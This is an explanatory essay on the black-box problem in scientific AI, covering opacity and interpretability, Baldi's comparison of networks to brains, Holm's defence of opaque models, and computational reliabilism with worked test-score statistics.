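# Whether scientists should insist on interpretable AI

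## What is the black-box problem, and why do scientists disagree about it?

The black-box problem is the difficulty of finding out how an artificial intelligence (AI) model arrives at its output. It occurs mainly with neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Training uses data to set the strength of each connection, and these strengths are the network's parameters. Scientists use neural networks to reconstruct particle tracks after a collision, for example, and to identify fossil pollen. They can see what goes into the network and what comes out, but usually nobody can say how it gets from one to the other, and such a model is called a black box.

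Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that science should not rely on a model until somebody understands it, while others hold that a model with a good record is a tool like any other and that scientists should use it. *Nature* reporter Davide Castelvecchi presented both positions in a feature for the journal in October 2016. The *Scientific American* reprint, *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, is still a convenient introduction to the dispute.

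### How a neural network stores what it learns

The units in a network's bottom layer take in raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A unit in the next layer multiplies each number it receives by the strength of the connection that carried it, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the sum and passes the outcome upwards. The top layer gives an answer, for example "cat" or "dog".

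When a neural network has very few units, anybody can read its parameters and see what it does. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes the perceptron, a 1958 ancestor of today's networks. Its output unit returns 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. For example, a perceptron might have two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, with a weight of 1 on both. If the threshold is 1.5, the sum exceeds it only when both inputs are 1, so the unit computes "and". If the threshold is 0.5, the unit computes "or".

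A training program, not a person, sets the parameters of a working network. The parameters start at arbitrary values. The program shows the network an example with a known answer, measures the error, and works out for each parameter whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error. It then moves each parameter a little in that direction. In symbols, each parameter w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η (eta) sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over many examples until the network gives mostly correct answers, including on data not used in training.

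Each training example shifts many parameters at once, and each parameter's final value comes from small shifts made over many examples. What the network has learned about cats therefore lies in the combined values of many parameters rather than in any one place, and most of those parameters also help it recognise dogs. In Castelvecchi's feature, Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, compared this to the way a brain stores a phone number. The first digit is "probably in a bunch of synapses", whereas a conventional database keeps it at a definite address.

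The resulting network is "structurally transparent", as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts it, because anyone with the file can read every parameter. Its inner workings are still hard to understand. Creel notes that a patient observer of a smaller network could even trace each unit's response to a new image and so predict the classification. That observer would still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed. Engineers wrote and understand the learning algorithm, but nobody wrote the algorithm that the network learned.

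Another obstacle is that the quantities a network computes on its way to an answer can be hard to interpret. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) gives an example from psychiatry. A psychiatrist who helps prepare brain scans for a model may pick out cortical thickness, which the profession knows how to measure and discuss. A deep network (one with many layers) can build its own intermediate quantities from weighted sums over patches of pixels. It is then difficult to tell how these quantities arose or whether they reflect anything that matters to psychiatry.

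Researchers are still studying how opaque neural networks are. In late 2025 *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the web page of the AI company Anthropic's interpretability researchers, stated that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still describes the interpretation of networks with billions of parameters as an unsolved problem. Work on single units has been more encouraging. One well-known unit in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took such units as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata attributes most of the confusion to flaws in that early network's design and to weak tools. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand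 most units, even in models with trillions of parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also report that individual units are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, though they find that a network's facts are spread over many units.

Researchers can know what each unit in a network responds to without knowing how all the units together produce a result. For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to explain this completely. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has now shifted substantially towards work that can help with AI safety within about 18 months. Present evidence suggests that researchers are beginning to understand the parts of a network but can't yet explain how the whole works.

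### Opacity, transparency and interpretability

A model is opaque when people cannot know everything relevant to judging its output. Transparency is the opposite of opacity, and it includes both access to code, data and parameters and an understanding of them. Interpretability is narrower, and is the degree to which people can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. A company that publishes all of a network's parameters makes it more transparent, but not necessarily more interpretable.

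*From inference to prediction* (2026), a study of machine learning in science, repeats the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's 2018 point that interpretability has no single definition. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler use "interpretability" for the structure of a model and "explainability" for the further step of connecting that structure with what a field already knows. By their definition, Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever value its constant takes, because the form of the law does not change. Explainability concerns how the learned values relate to the physical world.

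The idea of opacity comes from philosophical work on computer simulation that predates the widespread use of deep networks. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that is relevant to knowing its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being they are. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person. For example, one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another may find it too trivial to count.

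Humphreys holds that the computations behind most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, and that this opacity was new. Before the 1940s, theoretical scientists could not automate the steps from a theory to its applications so thoroughly that people lost sight of some of them. Humans now have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a problem he calls the anthropocentric predicament.

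A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Humphreys's 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* lists two sources of opacity: a computation may run too fast for humans to follow in detail, or no explicit algorithm may link its inputs to its outputs. Creel rejects speed as a source, because even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet anyone can check it afterwards from the code and the logs. Opacity comes instead from size and complexity. A person who printed out every step of a long program could need more than a lifetime to read them, and would still not know how the steps work together.

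In 2004 Humphreys concluded that when computational scientists cannot remove a model's opacity, they must stop insisting on transparency and improve the model by trial and error. Creel considers this premature because transparency comes in three forms, and scientists can often get the one a task requires without the others.

The first form is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the general rules by which a system turns an input into an output. Scientists often lack this knowledge of climate models, even though people wrote them. Modellers combine separate models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, and add patches with no basis in climate theory to make them run together. As the patches build up, the simple description of what the model does may no longer be accurate.

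The next kind of knowledge concerns the code, or how a particular program carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same calculation through two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. The results differed, which led them to coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. Scientists can therefore detect faults by comparing outputs as well as by inspecting the code.

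Creel's last form is knowledge of the run, meaning what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, balloon-borne telescopes measure faint radiation left over from the early universe, and cosmic rays can flip bits in the telescopes' electronics and corrupt the data. Such a fault leaves no trace in the algorithm or the code.

A trained neural network scores unevenly on this scheme. Its code is short, its units are easy to describe, and every run can be logged, but a map of its parts helps little because they are so small and numerous. It lacks the first form because nobody can state the rules it has learned. Ratti accepts much of what Humphreys wrote about the opacity of learned representations but argues against his pessimism. In Ratti's view, scientists keep meaningful control over other components of machine-learning research, which Humphreys neglected.

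A model may be opaque for reasons other than complexity. In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) illustrates secrecy with COMPAS, a program that United States courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its documentation indicates that the model is simple enough to understand, but outsiders cannot examine it because it is proprietary.

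The distinction between these causes matters because their remedies differ. A court or legislature can order a company to disclose a model, and a course in statistics will help a user who lacks the training. Neither measure helps an expert who has the whole network on a laptop and still cannot tell how it works. Scientists are divided over this expert's difficulty. The causes can also combine, as in a commercial language model that is both secret and too complex to follow.

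### The positions in 2016

Four years before Castelvecchi's feature appeared, Geoffrey Hinton's team at the University of Toronto showed that deep networks could classify photographs far better than any other AI approach. Scientists expected the same technique to pick out signals in radio astronomy and remove noise from gravitational-wave detectors. The feature opens with an early warning from 1991, when a self-driving vehicle's network had learned to steer by the grass at the roadside. It then turns to researchers who use and build such systems.

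Vincenzo Innocente, a physicist at the European particle-physics laboratory CERN who had pioneered the use of AI in the field, wanted insight as well as answers. Telling cats from dogs did not satisfy him as a scientist, because a scientist wants to be able to say that "the difference is such and such". Michael Tyka, a biophysicist and programmer at Google, similarly said that with deep learning "the knowledge gets baked into the network, rather than into us".

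The black-box problem matters in particle physics because algorithms decide which data to keep. Detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider register 600 million collision events each second, and the sorting procedure discards all but about 100. Creel reports that one of the collider's working groups was considering deep learning for this job. The new algorithms were faster than the old ones, but nobody could reconstruct why they kept some events and discarded others. Some physicists called the change "a nightmare". Innocente wants insight, but there is also a more basic worry that the network might discard the event somebody was looking for.

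Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at the University of Wyoming, had that second worry. In 2014 his team had found that images that look like noise or abstract patterns to people could fool neural networks. A network might mistake wiggly lines for a starfish, or black and yellow stripes for a school bus. The same images also fooled networks trained on different data, so the weakness was not limited to one badly made model. Clune feared that attackers could exploit it, for example to send a self-driving car into a billboard, and called on the field to "do hard science" to make machine learning more robust. Ratti still counts deliberate manipulations of this type among the errors peculiar to machine learning, and notes that scientists find them hard to anticipate.

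Baldi disagreed, and advised scientists to embrace deep learning without worrying about the black box, since they already trust their brains without knowing how they work. Stéphane Mallat, an applied mathematician in Paris, supported complex models for a different reason. He argued that some knowledge cannot be put into words, and that a good doctor takes 20 years to train because the information is not all in books. For the weather or the stock market, a short and simple description might not exist.

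The feature also reports on more transparent methods, such as Eureqa, which searches for formulae, and the Automatic Statistician, which explains its own analyses. Zoubin Ghahramani of the University of Cambridge, who developed the latter, thought deep learning was the wrong choice for many problems where people need interpretable answers. But the computer scientists Castelvecchi consulted saw transparent methods as a complement to deep learning, not a replacement. Such methods may do well on problems already described as a set of abstract facts, but they do less well at perception, which involves extracting those facts from raw data.

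The participants in the feature disagreed about what scientists should demand from neural networks besides good predictions, but none of them proposed giving them up.

### Trust, understanding and reasons

Clune was asking whether people can trust a network's output. Many regard transparency as the natural basis for trust, because someone who understands a model can work out where it will fail. Doboszewski and Elder reply that trust has other sources, as philosophers of experiment have long argued about instruments such as microscopes, which people may rely on without knowing how they work. Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers can likewise trust an opaque model because of its performance, without insisting on looking inside, but only where other methods provide independent checks on the results.

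Innocente and Tyka were asking whether a result gives scientists any understanding, so a perfect record would not satisfy them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* connects this question to a roughly century-old debate. The logical positivists, a school of philosophers, stressed relationships between observable things and distrusted theories about what nobody can observe, but scientists have continued to explain the world with genes, quarks and fields. A network that maps observations directly onto predictions can do without any such theory, and the paper holds that prediction alone is not enough for deep scientific understanding. Creel gives a more exact reason. On some leading accounts, explaining a phenomenon means identifying the parts of a mechanism and how they interact, and a system that shows only its inputs and outputs cannot provide that.

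How much understanding a scientist needs depends on the job. Gambhir and colleagues argue that, in general, a model has little or no scientific value if nobody can even partly understand it, validate it or relate it to earlier knowledge. They accept a black box that merely imitates an existing simulation at higher speed, provided it reproduces the original accurately, because the original already contains the physics. Machine learning may one day underlie both the Event Horizon Telescope's images of black holes and a claim to have discovered a new law of nature, but the claim would have to meet a much higher standard of interpretability.

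Demands for explanation also come from the people a decision affects. Ghahramani pointed out that in many countries a bank must legally explain why it refused a loan. Ellie Dobson, a data scientist quoted in the Scientific American reprint, made a similar point about public institutions, saying that the Bank of England could not blame a black box if an interest-rate decision went wrong. Creel, writing soon after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, described the regulation as including a "right to explanation" for people subject to automated decisions.

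Even if the bank is right that the applicant would default, it still owes the applicant a reason that a person without technical training can follow and contest. That reason may not explain to a physicist how the model works, and an explanation that does may be useless to the applicant. In the feature, the computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi imagined a network that accurately predicts breast cancer from signs that no doctor can name. The network's record could justify trusting it, but a woman deciding whether to have a breast removed would not know what her risk factor was.

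## Does trusting our own brains justify trusting neural networks?

In 2016 Pierre Baldi answered scientists who distrust black boxes by saying that each of them carries one in the head. He did not develop the point then, but other defenders of opaque models have since made it at greater length. In steps, the argument is:

1. Scientists rely on brains, both their own and other people's, and it is reasonable for them to do so.
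2. Nobody knows how a brain produces its judgements.
3. It can therefore be reasonable to rely on something without knowing how it works.
4. Ignorance of how a neural network works is therefore no bar to relying on it.

The second premise is the easiest to defend. In *Pierre Baldi* (2023), David Zierler's interview for the Caltech Heritage Project, Baldi said that an experimenter could store a single bit of information in a mouse's brain and nobody could say where it was. Learning is just as puzzling, which Baldi illustrated by imagining everything a million times larger. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, would then be the size of a fist, and a tennis player's racket would be about 1,000 kilometres away from it. The synapse must strengthen or weaken in whatever way improves the player's tennis, although only its immediate chemical surroundings can affect it. Neural networks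 solve this problem by gradient descent, which reduces the error in small steps. Baldi thinks that brains must do something similar, but nobody has proved it. Researchers therefore know more about how a network learns than about how a brain does.

Anyone who holds that scientists should never rely on what they do not understand must give up either that rule or their reliance on brains, whether or not networks resemble brains. But nobody in the 2016 feature held such a rule, and Baldi went further by telling scientists to embrace deep learning without worrying about its opacity. The argument supports that advice only if networks share the features that make it reasonable to rely on brains. Opacity is not one of those features, since a roulette wheel is also opaque to gamblers and doctors have no reason to rely on one to read a mammogram.

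Brains and neural networks both scatter the information they store, as Baldi illustrated with the phone number. This helps explain why networks are opaque, but has little bearing on whether they are reliable. Baldi does not assume the likeness goes deep. In New University's *UCI Professor Dr. Pierre Baldi Discusses Artificial Intelligence Applications and Deep Learning* (2021), he said he asks himself every day whether to copy the brain or "go in a completely different direction".

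Relying on one's own brain also differs from relying on anything else, because nobody can choose to stop using their brain or check it without using it. A laboratory can decline to use a network, so a closer comparison is with another person whose judgement one chooses to accept, such as Stéphane Mallat's experienced doctor. Mallat says in the Scientific American reprint that the doctor, asked to justify a diagnosis, will give some reasons, but they leave out much of what the doctor knows. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. Patients rely on it every day, and nobody thinks doctors should stop diagnosing until they can state everything that went into a diagnosis.

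Mallat's example supports Baldi's conclusion better than Baldi's own, because patients have a choice. But much of a doctor's training is supervised practice, in which senior doctors correct the trainee's mistakes. Patients rely on that training as well as on the doctor's brain.

### Three uses for a black box

Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, published a fuller defence, *In defense of the black box*, in *Science* in April 2019. She had informally asked colleagues in the physical sciences and engineering why they did not use methods such as deep learning. A substantial majority said the main reason was that they did not know how to interpret the results. Holm published no figures, so it is hard to say how common this attitude was. But in *Pierre Baldi's New Book Explores 'Deep Learning in Science'*, a UC Irvine interview about his 2021 textbook, Baldi said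 that ten or more of his colleagues in the university's physics department were using machine learning.

Holm took her colleagues' objection seriously but thought that rejecting all black boxes might be hasty. Scientists and engineers base many decisions on judgement and experience, which she described as the outcome of their own "deep learning". Other people routinely accept their conclusions without fully understanding where they came from. She then gave three cases in which an opaque answer is useful.

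One case where scientists can reasonably use a network they can't interpret is when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the benefit of a right one. Materials scientists often need to know which pixels in an image belong to which object, and usually somebody has to trace the outlines by hand. This takes so long that researchers design doctoral projects to need as little of it as possible. A network can do the job well, though imperfectly, and a few disputed pixels matter less than the time it saves a graduate student.

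Holm also recommended using a black box when it gives the best results available, even if errors have serious consequences. Her example was cancer detection, where AI systems had improved radiologists' performance. She noted that this use caused little controversy, partly because a doctor checks the answer. Self-driving cars were more controversial because nobody can step in. She expected them eventually to be safer than human drivers, but thought that deciding to hand over control would also involve questions of fairness and accountability, which accident statistics cannot settle.

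Her last case was the black box as a source of ideas. Scientists had trained a network to diagnose diabetic eye disease from retinal images, and it did at least as well as a committee of specialists. Such a system could also tell a patient's sex from the image. Nobody had noticed before that male and female retinas differ, and researchers set out to learn how and why, using interpretable methods.

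Holm set limits on this argument. The first two cases assume that the network works as it should and that its user can estimate the consequences of its errors. Real networks may be biased, fail on data unlike their training data, or be easy to fool. These faults can also make that estimate wrong, because a model with a blind spot can make a disastrous decision that nobody allowed for. Holm also accepted that a black box cannot reveal causes or provide understanding.

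Holm's cases depend on the comparison with brains less than her introduction suggests. A scientist who uses a network for ideas does not have to trust it, because the ideas still have to pass a test. In the other cases, whether to use the network depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm its errors do. Good results on both measures would justify using it even if everybody understood brains perfectly. Human performance is then only a benchmark for the network to beat. Philosophers who hold that a good enough track record can justify belief by itself call their view computational reliabilism.

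### Why people rely on human judgement

People have watched one another make judgements for thousands of years, in all sorts of conditions, so they know roughly when human judgement fails. Tired observers miss things, and researchers are more likely to see a result they hope for, so colleagues guard against these mistakes. Networks usually have a much shorter record, and they can make mistakes that no person would, as Jeff Clune's fooling images showed. In the Scientific American reprint, the roboticist Hod Lipson compares the situation to meeting intelligent aliens whose eyes have receptors for a fourth colour. Lipson meant that the aliens would find it hard to explain what they see, but it would be equally hard for us to guess where they would go wrong.

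Colleagues can also question a person. Holm imagined an engineer and an AI system that had both learned to predict whether a bridge would collapse. Only the engineer could explain the prediction with physical models that other people can evaluate. The engineer is also responsible for the bridge and may lose their career over a bad one. A network can't be held responsible in this way, so the responsibility falls on whoever chose to use it, who may have no good way to tell whether a particular prediction is sound.

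A more basic objection is that scientists do not simply trust brains, despite what Baldi's first premise might suggest. A doctor who is convinced that a drug works still has to test it, ideally in a trial where neither doctors nor patients know who is taking the drug, because sincere and experienced doctors have often been wrong. Other groups then repeat the work, and reviewers look for errors in the reasoning. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure made a related point in a 2021 article in *Minds and Machines*, arguing that the analogy between minds and neural networks suffers from an "atomistic bias" because it leaves out the social and institutional side of human reasoning.

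This objection weakens the first premise but still allows a more modest conclusion. If trials and replication let scientists use opaque brains, the same checks may let them use opaque networks too. Scientists can test a network on new data with the answers withheld and compare its results with those of another method.

Agreement is a weaker check on networks than on people. When several scientists independently reach the same result, their agreement is some evidence for it because they have different training and different weaknesses. Baldi and Segerie, in *The Parallels Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence Safety*, point out that people can copy an AI system exactly, which they can't do with a brain. A thousand copies of a network will share all its faults, so their agreement adds no evidence. Even separately trained networks may share a weakness, as they did with Clune's images.

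### Can people explain their own judgements?

The engineer's advantage over the AI system seems to depend on being able to give the real reasons for a prediction. Psychologists have doubted that people can do this reliably. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in their 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know*, which Holm cites. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and almost all of them denied that it might have had an effect when the experimenters asked.

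Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements. Instead, people infer a plausible reason from general ideas about why people do things, much as an onlooker would. Other psychologists thought this too sweeping. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report their thoughts accurately while carrying out a task, but are more likely to make errors when they have to explain themselves afterwards.

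If a doctor's explanation may be partly guesswork, a network that offers no explanation is at less of a disadvantage than it first appears. But scientists also use stated reasons to check conclusions, and they can do this even when the reasons don't describe how someone reached the conclusion. A mathematician may have no idea how a proof came to mind, but other mathematicians can still check it. Similarly, a shopper who praises the knit of the right-hand pair of stockings may be wrong about why she chose it, but anyone who compares the stockings can see that her claim about the knit is false. Colleagues can test an engineer's stated grounds in the same way, but if a network gives only a prediction, they can test only the prediction.

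In a 2019 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, John Zerilli and three colleagues asked whether people hold machines to a double standard. They reviewed evidence that much human decision-making is far from transparent, and worried that some proposed rules for AI would require more transparency than is necessary or helpful. People justify a decision by citing their beliefs and desires, and a judge is not expected to describe the neurons involved in a ruling. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues thought that explanations of an algorithm's decisions should be similar, and need not describe its internal structure.

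Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *AI & Society* that a double standard is sometimes right, and described two kinds of situation where algorithms should be more transparent than people. Maclure wanted the law to require organisations that automate important decisions to show that they can explain and justify those decisions. He did not think this always requires an interpretable algorithm, because institutions can sometimes provide the justification instead.

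It can be fair to ask more of a machine than of a person. A laboratory that hires an experienced microscopist already knows a good deal about human eyesight and how it fails. It knows less about a new network, so it needs more evidence to be equally confident. Zerilli and colleagues argue persuasively against demanding a complete account of a network's parts, since nobody could give one for a person. But they were writing about tools for making decisions, and many scientists want instead to understand what they are studying. If a physicist asks what distinguishes two kinds of particle, pointing out that people are opaque too doesn't answer the question.

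### Examining a network and examining a brain

Anyone who has a network's file can switch off a unit and rerun the network on the same input, which nobody can do with a person. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare the choices of many shoppers, because a shopper who has chosen once remembers doing so. A researcher who suspected that a network favoured items on the right could show it four items in all 24 orders, starting from the same state each time, and measure the effect directly. Baldi and Segerie suggest that AI may be easier to interpret than natural intelligence because researchers can control experiments on artificial networks much more closely than experiments on biological ones.

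Networks are easier to examine than brains, which is a point in their favour but also weakens the argument from the brain. People accept not knowing how brains work because they have little choice, whereas their ignorance about a network depends partly on how hard they have tried to examine it. A scientist who could run a revealing test in an afternoon, but doesn't, cannot reasonably use the excuse that nobody understands brains either. The excuse is better when the test would take years, when no suitable method exists, or when a company keeps the parameters secret, although in that last case the scientist could look for another model.

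### Baldi's position since 2016

Baldi has worked on the theory of deep learning for decades, and he told Zierler that people who call it a black box without any theory are wrong. He said the body of theory is growing, though it is not well known and does not always give answers that people can use in practice.

Training a neural network is like walking downhill on a landscape where height represents error, and in principle the network could get stuck in a hollow that is not the lowest point. In the late 1980s, Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved that the landscape has no such hollows for one simple class of networks, whose units only add up weighted inputs. Such theorems help explain why training works, but not why a particular network flagged a particular mammogram. Baldi can therefore be right that deep learning has a theory, even though his critics are right that a trained network is a black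 box.

Baldi was much less relaxed about large language models. "We don't really understand how they work," he told Zierler, and he was very worried about their possible effects on, for example, elections and labour markets. He had signed two letters calling for a moratorium or slowdown in AI research. According to Shani Murray of UC Irvine, he signed the open letter of spring 2023 on its first day. The letter called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and warned of systems that "not even their creators" could understand, predict or reliably control. Baldi doubted that a real pause was possible and later said that the letters were a way to attract attention.

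Baldi's 2016 advice is compatible with the letters he signed in 2023. He was advising scientists analysing data, whose mistakes usually waste time or spoil a result, whereas the letters concerned systems that could affect whole societies. Holm's reasoning also implies that opaque answers are harder to justify when errors are more serious.

In 2016, Baldi used the brain as an example of a black box that people trust. By 2023 he was saying that human intelligence "is not particularly safe either", and that people have needed parents, laws and institutions to control it. He developed this idea with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris. Baldi and Segerie count transparency among the protections that societies use, and remark that "we generally do not trust statements without justification". They think progress in interpretability would matter a good deal for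 AI safety, and they warn that AI systems may work on different principles from brains. Their remark about justification is hard to reconcile with the claim that people simply trust their brains, but it fairly describes how scientists treat one another's results.

In an essay from about 2024, Baldi argued that engineers need a science of AI to build safe AI, just as they need fluid dynamics to build safe aeroplanes. He wanted governments to pay for a very large computing centre, because universities cannot afford to train and study the most advanced models themselves. His applied research includes a 2025 paper called *Chemically Informed Deep Learning for Interpretable Radical Reaction Prediction*, whose title suggests that he and his co-authors think interpretability is worth having when they can get it.

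## Can a method be shown to be reliable without knowing how it works?

A scientist who cannot interpret a network needs some other reason to believe its output, and computational reliabilism is one account of what that reason could be. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's general theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If the machine has made one good cup, the next will probably be good too, whereas a bad machine may make one good cup by luck and then a bad one. The person drinking the coffee doesn't need to know anything about the machine.

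In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied this theory to computer simulations. They were replying to Humphreys, who had pointed out that no human can follow all the steps of most simulations. If people had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe very little of computational science. Durán and Formanek drop this requirement and argue that researchers may believe a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

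Goldman's theory is too lenient for science as it stands, because it does not require the believer to have any grounds for thinking the process reliable. It would allow a researcher who happened to have an excellent simulation to believe its results without ever testing it. Durán and Formanek therefore require the researcher to give reasons for trusting the methods used to test the simulation, though not to follow the computation. They mention a well-known simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which starts from a random arrangement of households. If the random number generator is faulty, researchers cannot trust the results, so they have to check the generator too. Each check may need another, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. People who insist on transparency have the same difficulty, since someone who reads every line of a program still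 relies on the hardware that runs it.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves the intended equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements. Robustness analysis tests whether several differently built models agree. For example, Ajelli and colleagues compared an epidemic simulation that represented individual Italians with one that divided the population into a grid of cells. The other two sources are a method's history of successes and failures, and expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

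Verification is hard to apply to neural networks. A programmer can check whether a simulation solves its equations, but nobody wrote down in advance which function a trained network should compute. Programmers can still verify the training code. To check the network itself, scientists rely much more on comparing its answers with known ones.

### Durán's reliability indicators

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended computational reliabilism from simulations to other algorithms, particularly machine learning. He defines reliability as an algorithm's propensity to give true outputs, including in cases that nobody has tried yet. A good track record is only part of the evidence for it. He calls the pieces of evidence reliability indicators and sorts them into three kinds.

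The most familiar kind of evidence that a method is reliable is its technical performance. Doctors who use an algorithm to predict how a disease will progress can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Past failures are evidence too. Durán cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose makers tested its software too little to catch bugs that gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent a software fault from causing a catastrophe.

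Durán also looks at how well an algorithm fits with scientific knowledge. His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The system used a graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán imagines a second system that makes the same suggestion after merely finding patterns in data. Researchers would have less reason to believe the second system's suggestion, at least until they had related it to what they knew about the disease and run clinical trials.

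The last indicator is other scientists' scrutiny of the output, which Durán calls the social construction of reliability. After the BenevolentAI team announced its result, Favalli and colleagues warned that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as herpes. The team largely accepted that this was a danger for some patients, and further laboratory tests supported its belief in the drug. The debate helped establish when doctors could rely on the suggestion, which a test score could not have done.

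Durán contrasts this with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. The network had an AUC of 0.954, which means that it had a 95.4 per cent chance of giving a randomly chosen criminal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal, compared with 50 per cent for guesswork. Durán misreads this as meaning that it classified about 95 per cent of faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that it had originally found a real pattern in the photographs.

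A real pattern may have nothing to do with criminality. The network might have learned whom the police tend to arrest, or it might have used a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the question. The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls this problem link uncertainty, a lack of evidence that what a model has learned corresponds to what it is meant to be about. Durán objects that Wu and Zhang ignored everything psychologists, sociologists and lawyers know about crime. On his account, their network is unreliable despite its score.

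Durán is right about the network, but the example makes computational reliabilism look closer to transparency than he suggests. He presents it as an alternative because its evidence comes from outside the algorithm. Yet he counts BenevolentAI's graph as a reason to think the system reliable, and earlier in the same chapter he uses that graph to illustrate how people can make the system transparent. Somebody has to know at least roughly what is inside an algorithm to say that it incorporates accepted science. Scientists often can't point to anything like this graph in a deep network trained on raw images, so they have to rely more on tests and on their colleagues' scrutiny.

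Durán also gives no rule for weighing the indicators or deciding when there are enough. He says their importance depends on the context and accepts that they may conflict. The same is probably true of scientific evidence in general, but it means two careful laboratories could apply his theory to the same network and disagree about whether to believe its results.

### What a perfect test score proves

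Tests do at least produce numbers. Suppose a laboratory tries a network on 1,000 cases with known answers and it makes no mistakes. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a network that rarely errs can get through 1,000 cases by luck. If it is wrong in a proportion p of all cases, and the test cases are independent, the chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls as p rises, and it reaches 5 per cent when

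(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If a laboratory tests a network on 1,000 cases and finds no mistakes, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.3 per cent, because a network with a higher error rate would make at least one mistake in more than 95 per cent of such tests. After n cases without a mistake, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bring the limit down to one error in a million cases, the laboratory would need about three million cases without a mistake.

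The calculation needs no information about how the network works, so it is a good example of what reliabilists have in mind. But it holds only if the cases are independent and the laboratory did not choose the network by its score on the same test. A thousand images from 50 patients are not 1,000 independent cases, because a network that can read one image of a patient can probably read the others. If 20 networks each have an error rate of 0.3 per cent and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score is about 64 per cent, so a laboratory that reported only that network would be reporting a lucky result.

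It is also hard to say which cases the record covers. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 test cases involved a rare type of tumour. The network got all 20 right, but by the same calculation its error rate for that type could be as high as 14 per cent. A doctor whose patient has the rare tumour should use that figure rather than 0.3 per cent. But the error rate may also depend on the patient's age or the machine that took the picture. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Every use of a method belongs to many classes of cases, and the method may be reliable in some but not in others.

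Understanding how the network recognises tumours would help a great deal here, because the laboratory could then work out which differences between patients affect the network's results, and test those. Without that knowledge, the laboratory has to guess which groups to examine separately, and may miss the one where the network fails.

The problem gets worse when the network is used on data from a new source. These data may differ from the data it was tested on, which is called a distribution shift, and the rule of three does not apply to data of a new kind. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients. It had some success in the United States, although reporters found that IBM had exaggerated it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the judgement of local doctors. Durán concludes that an algorithm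 may be reliable only locally.

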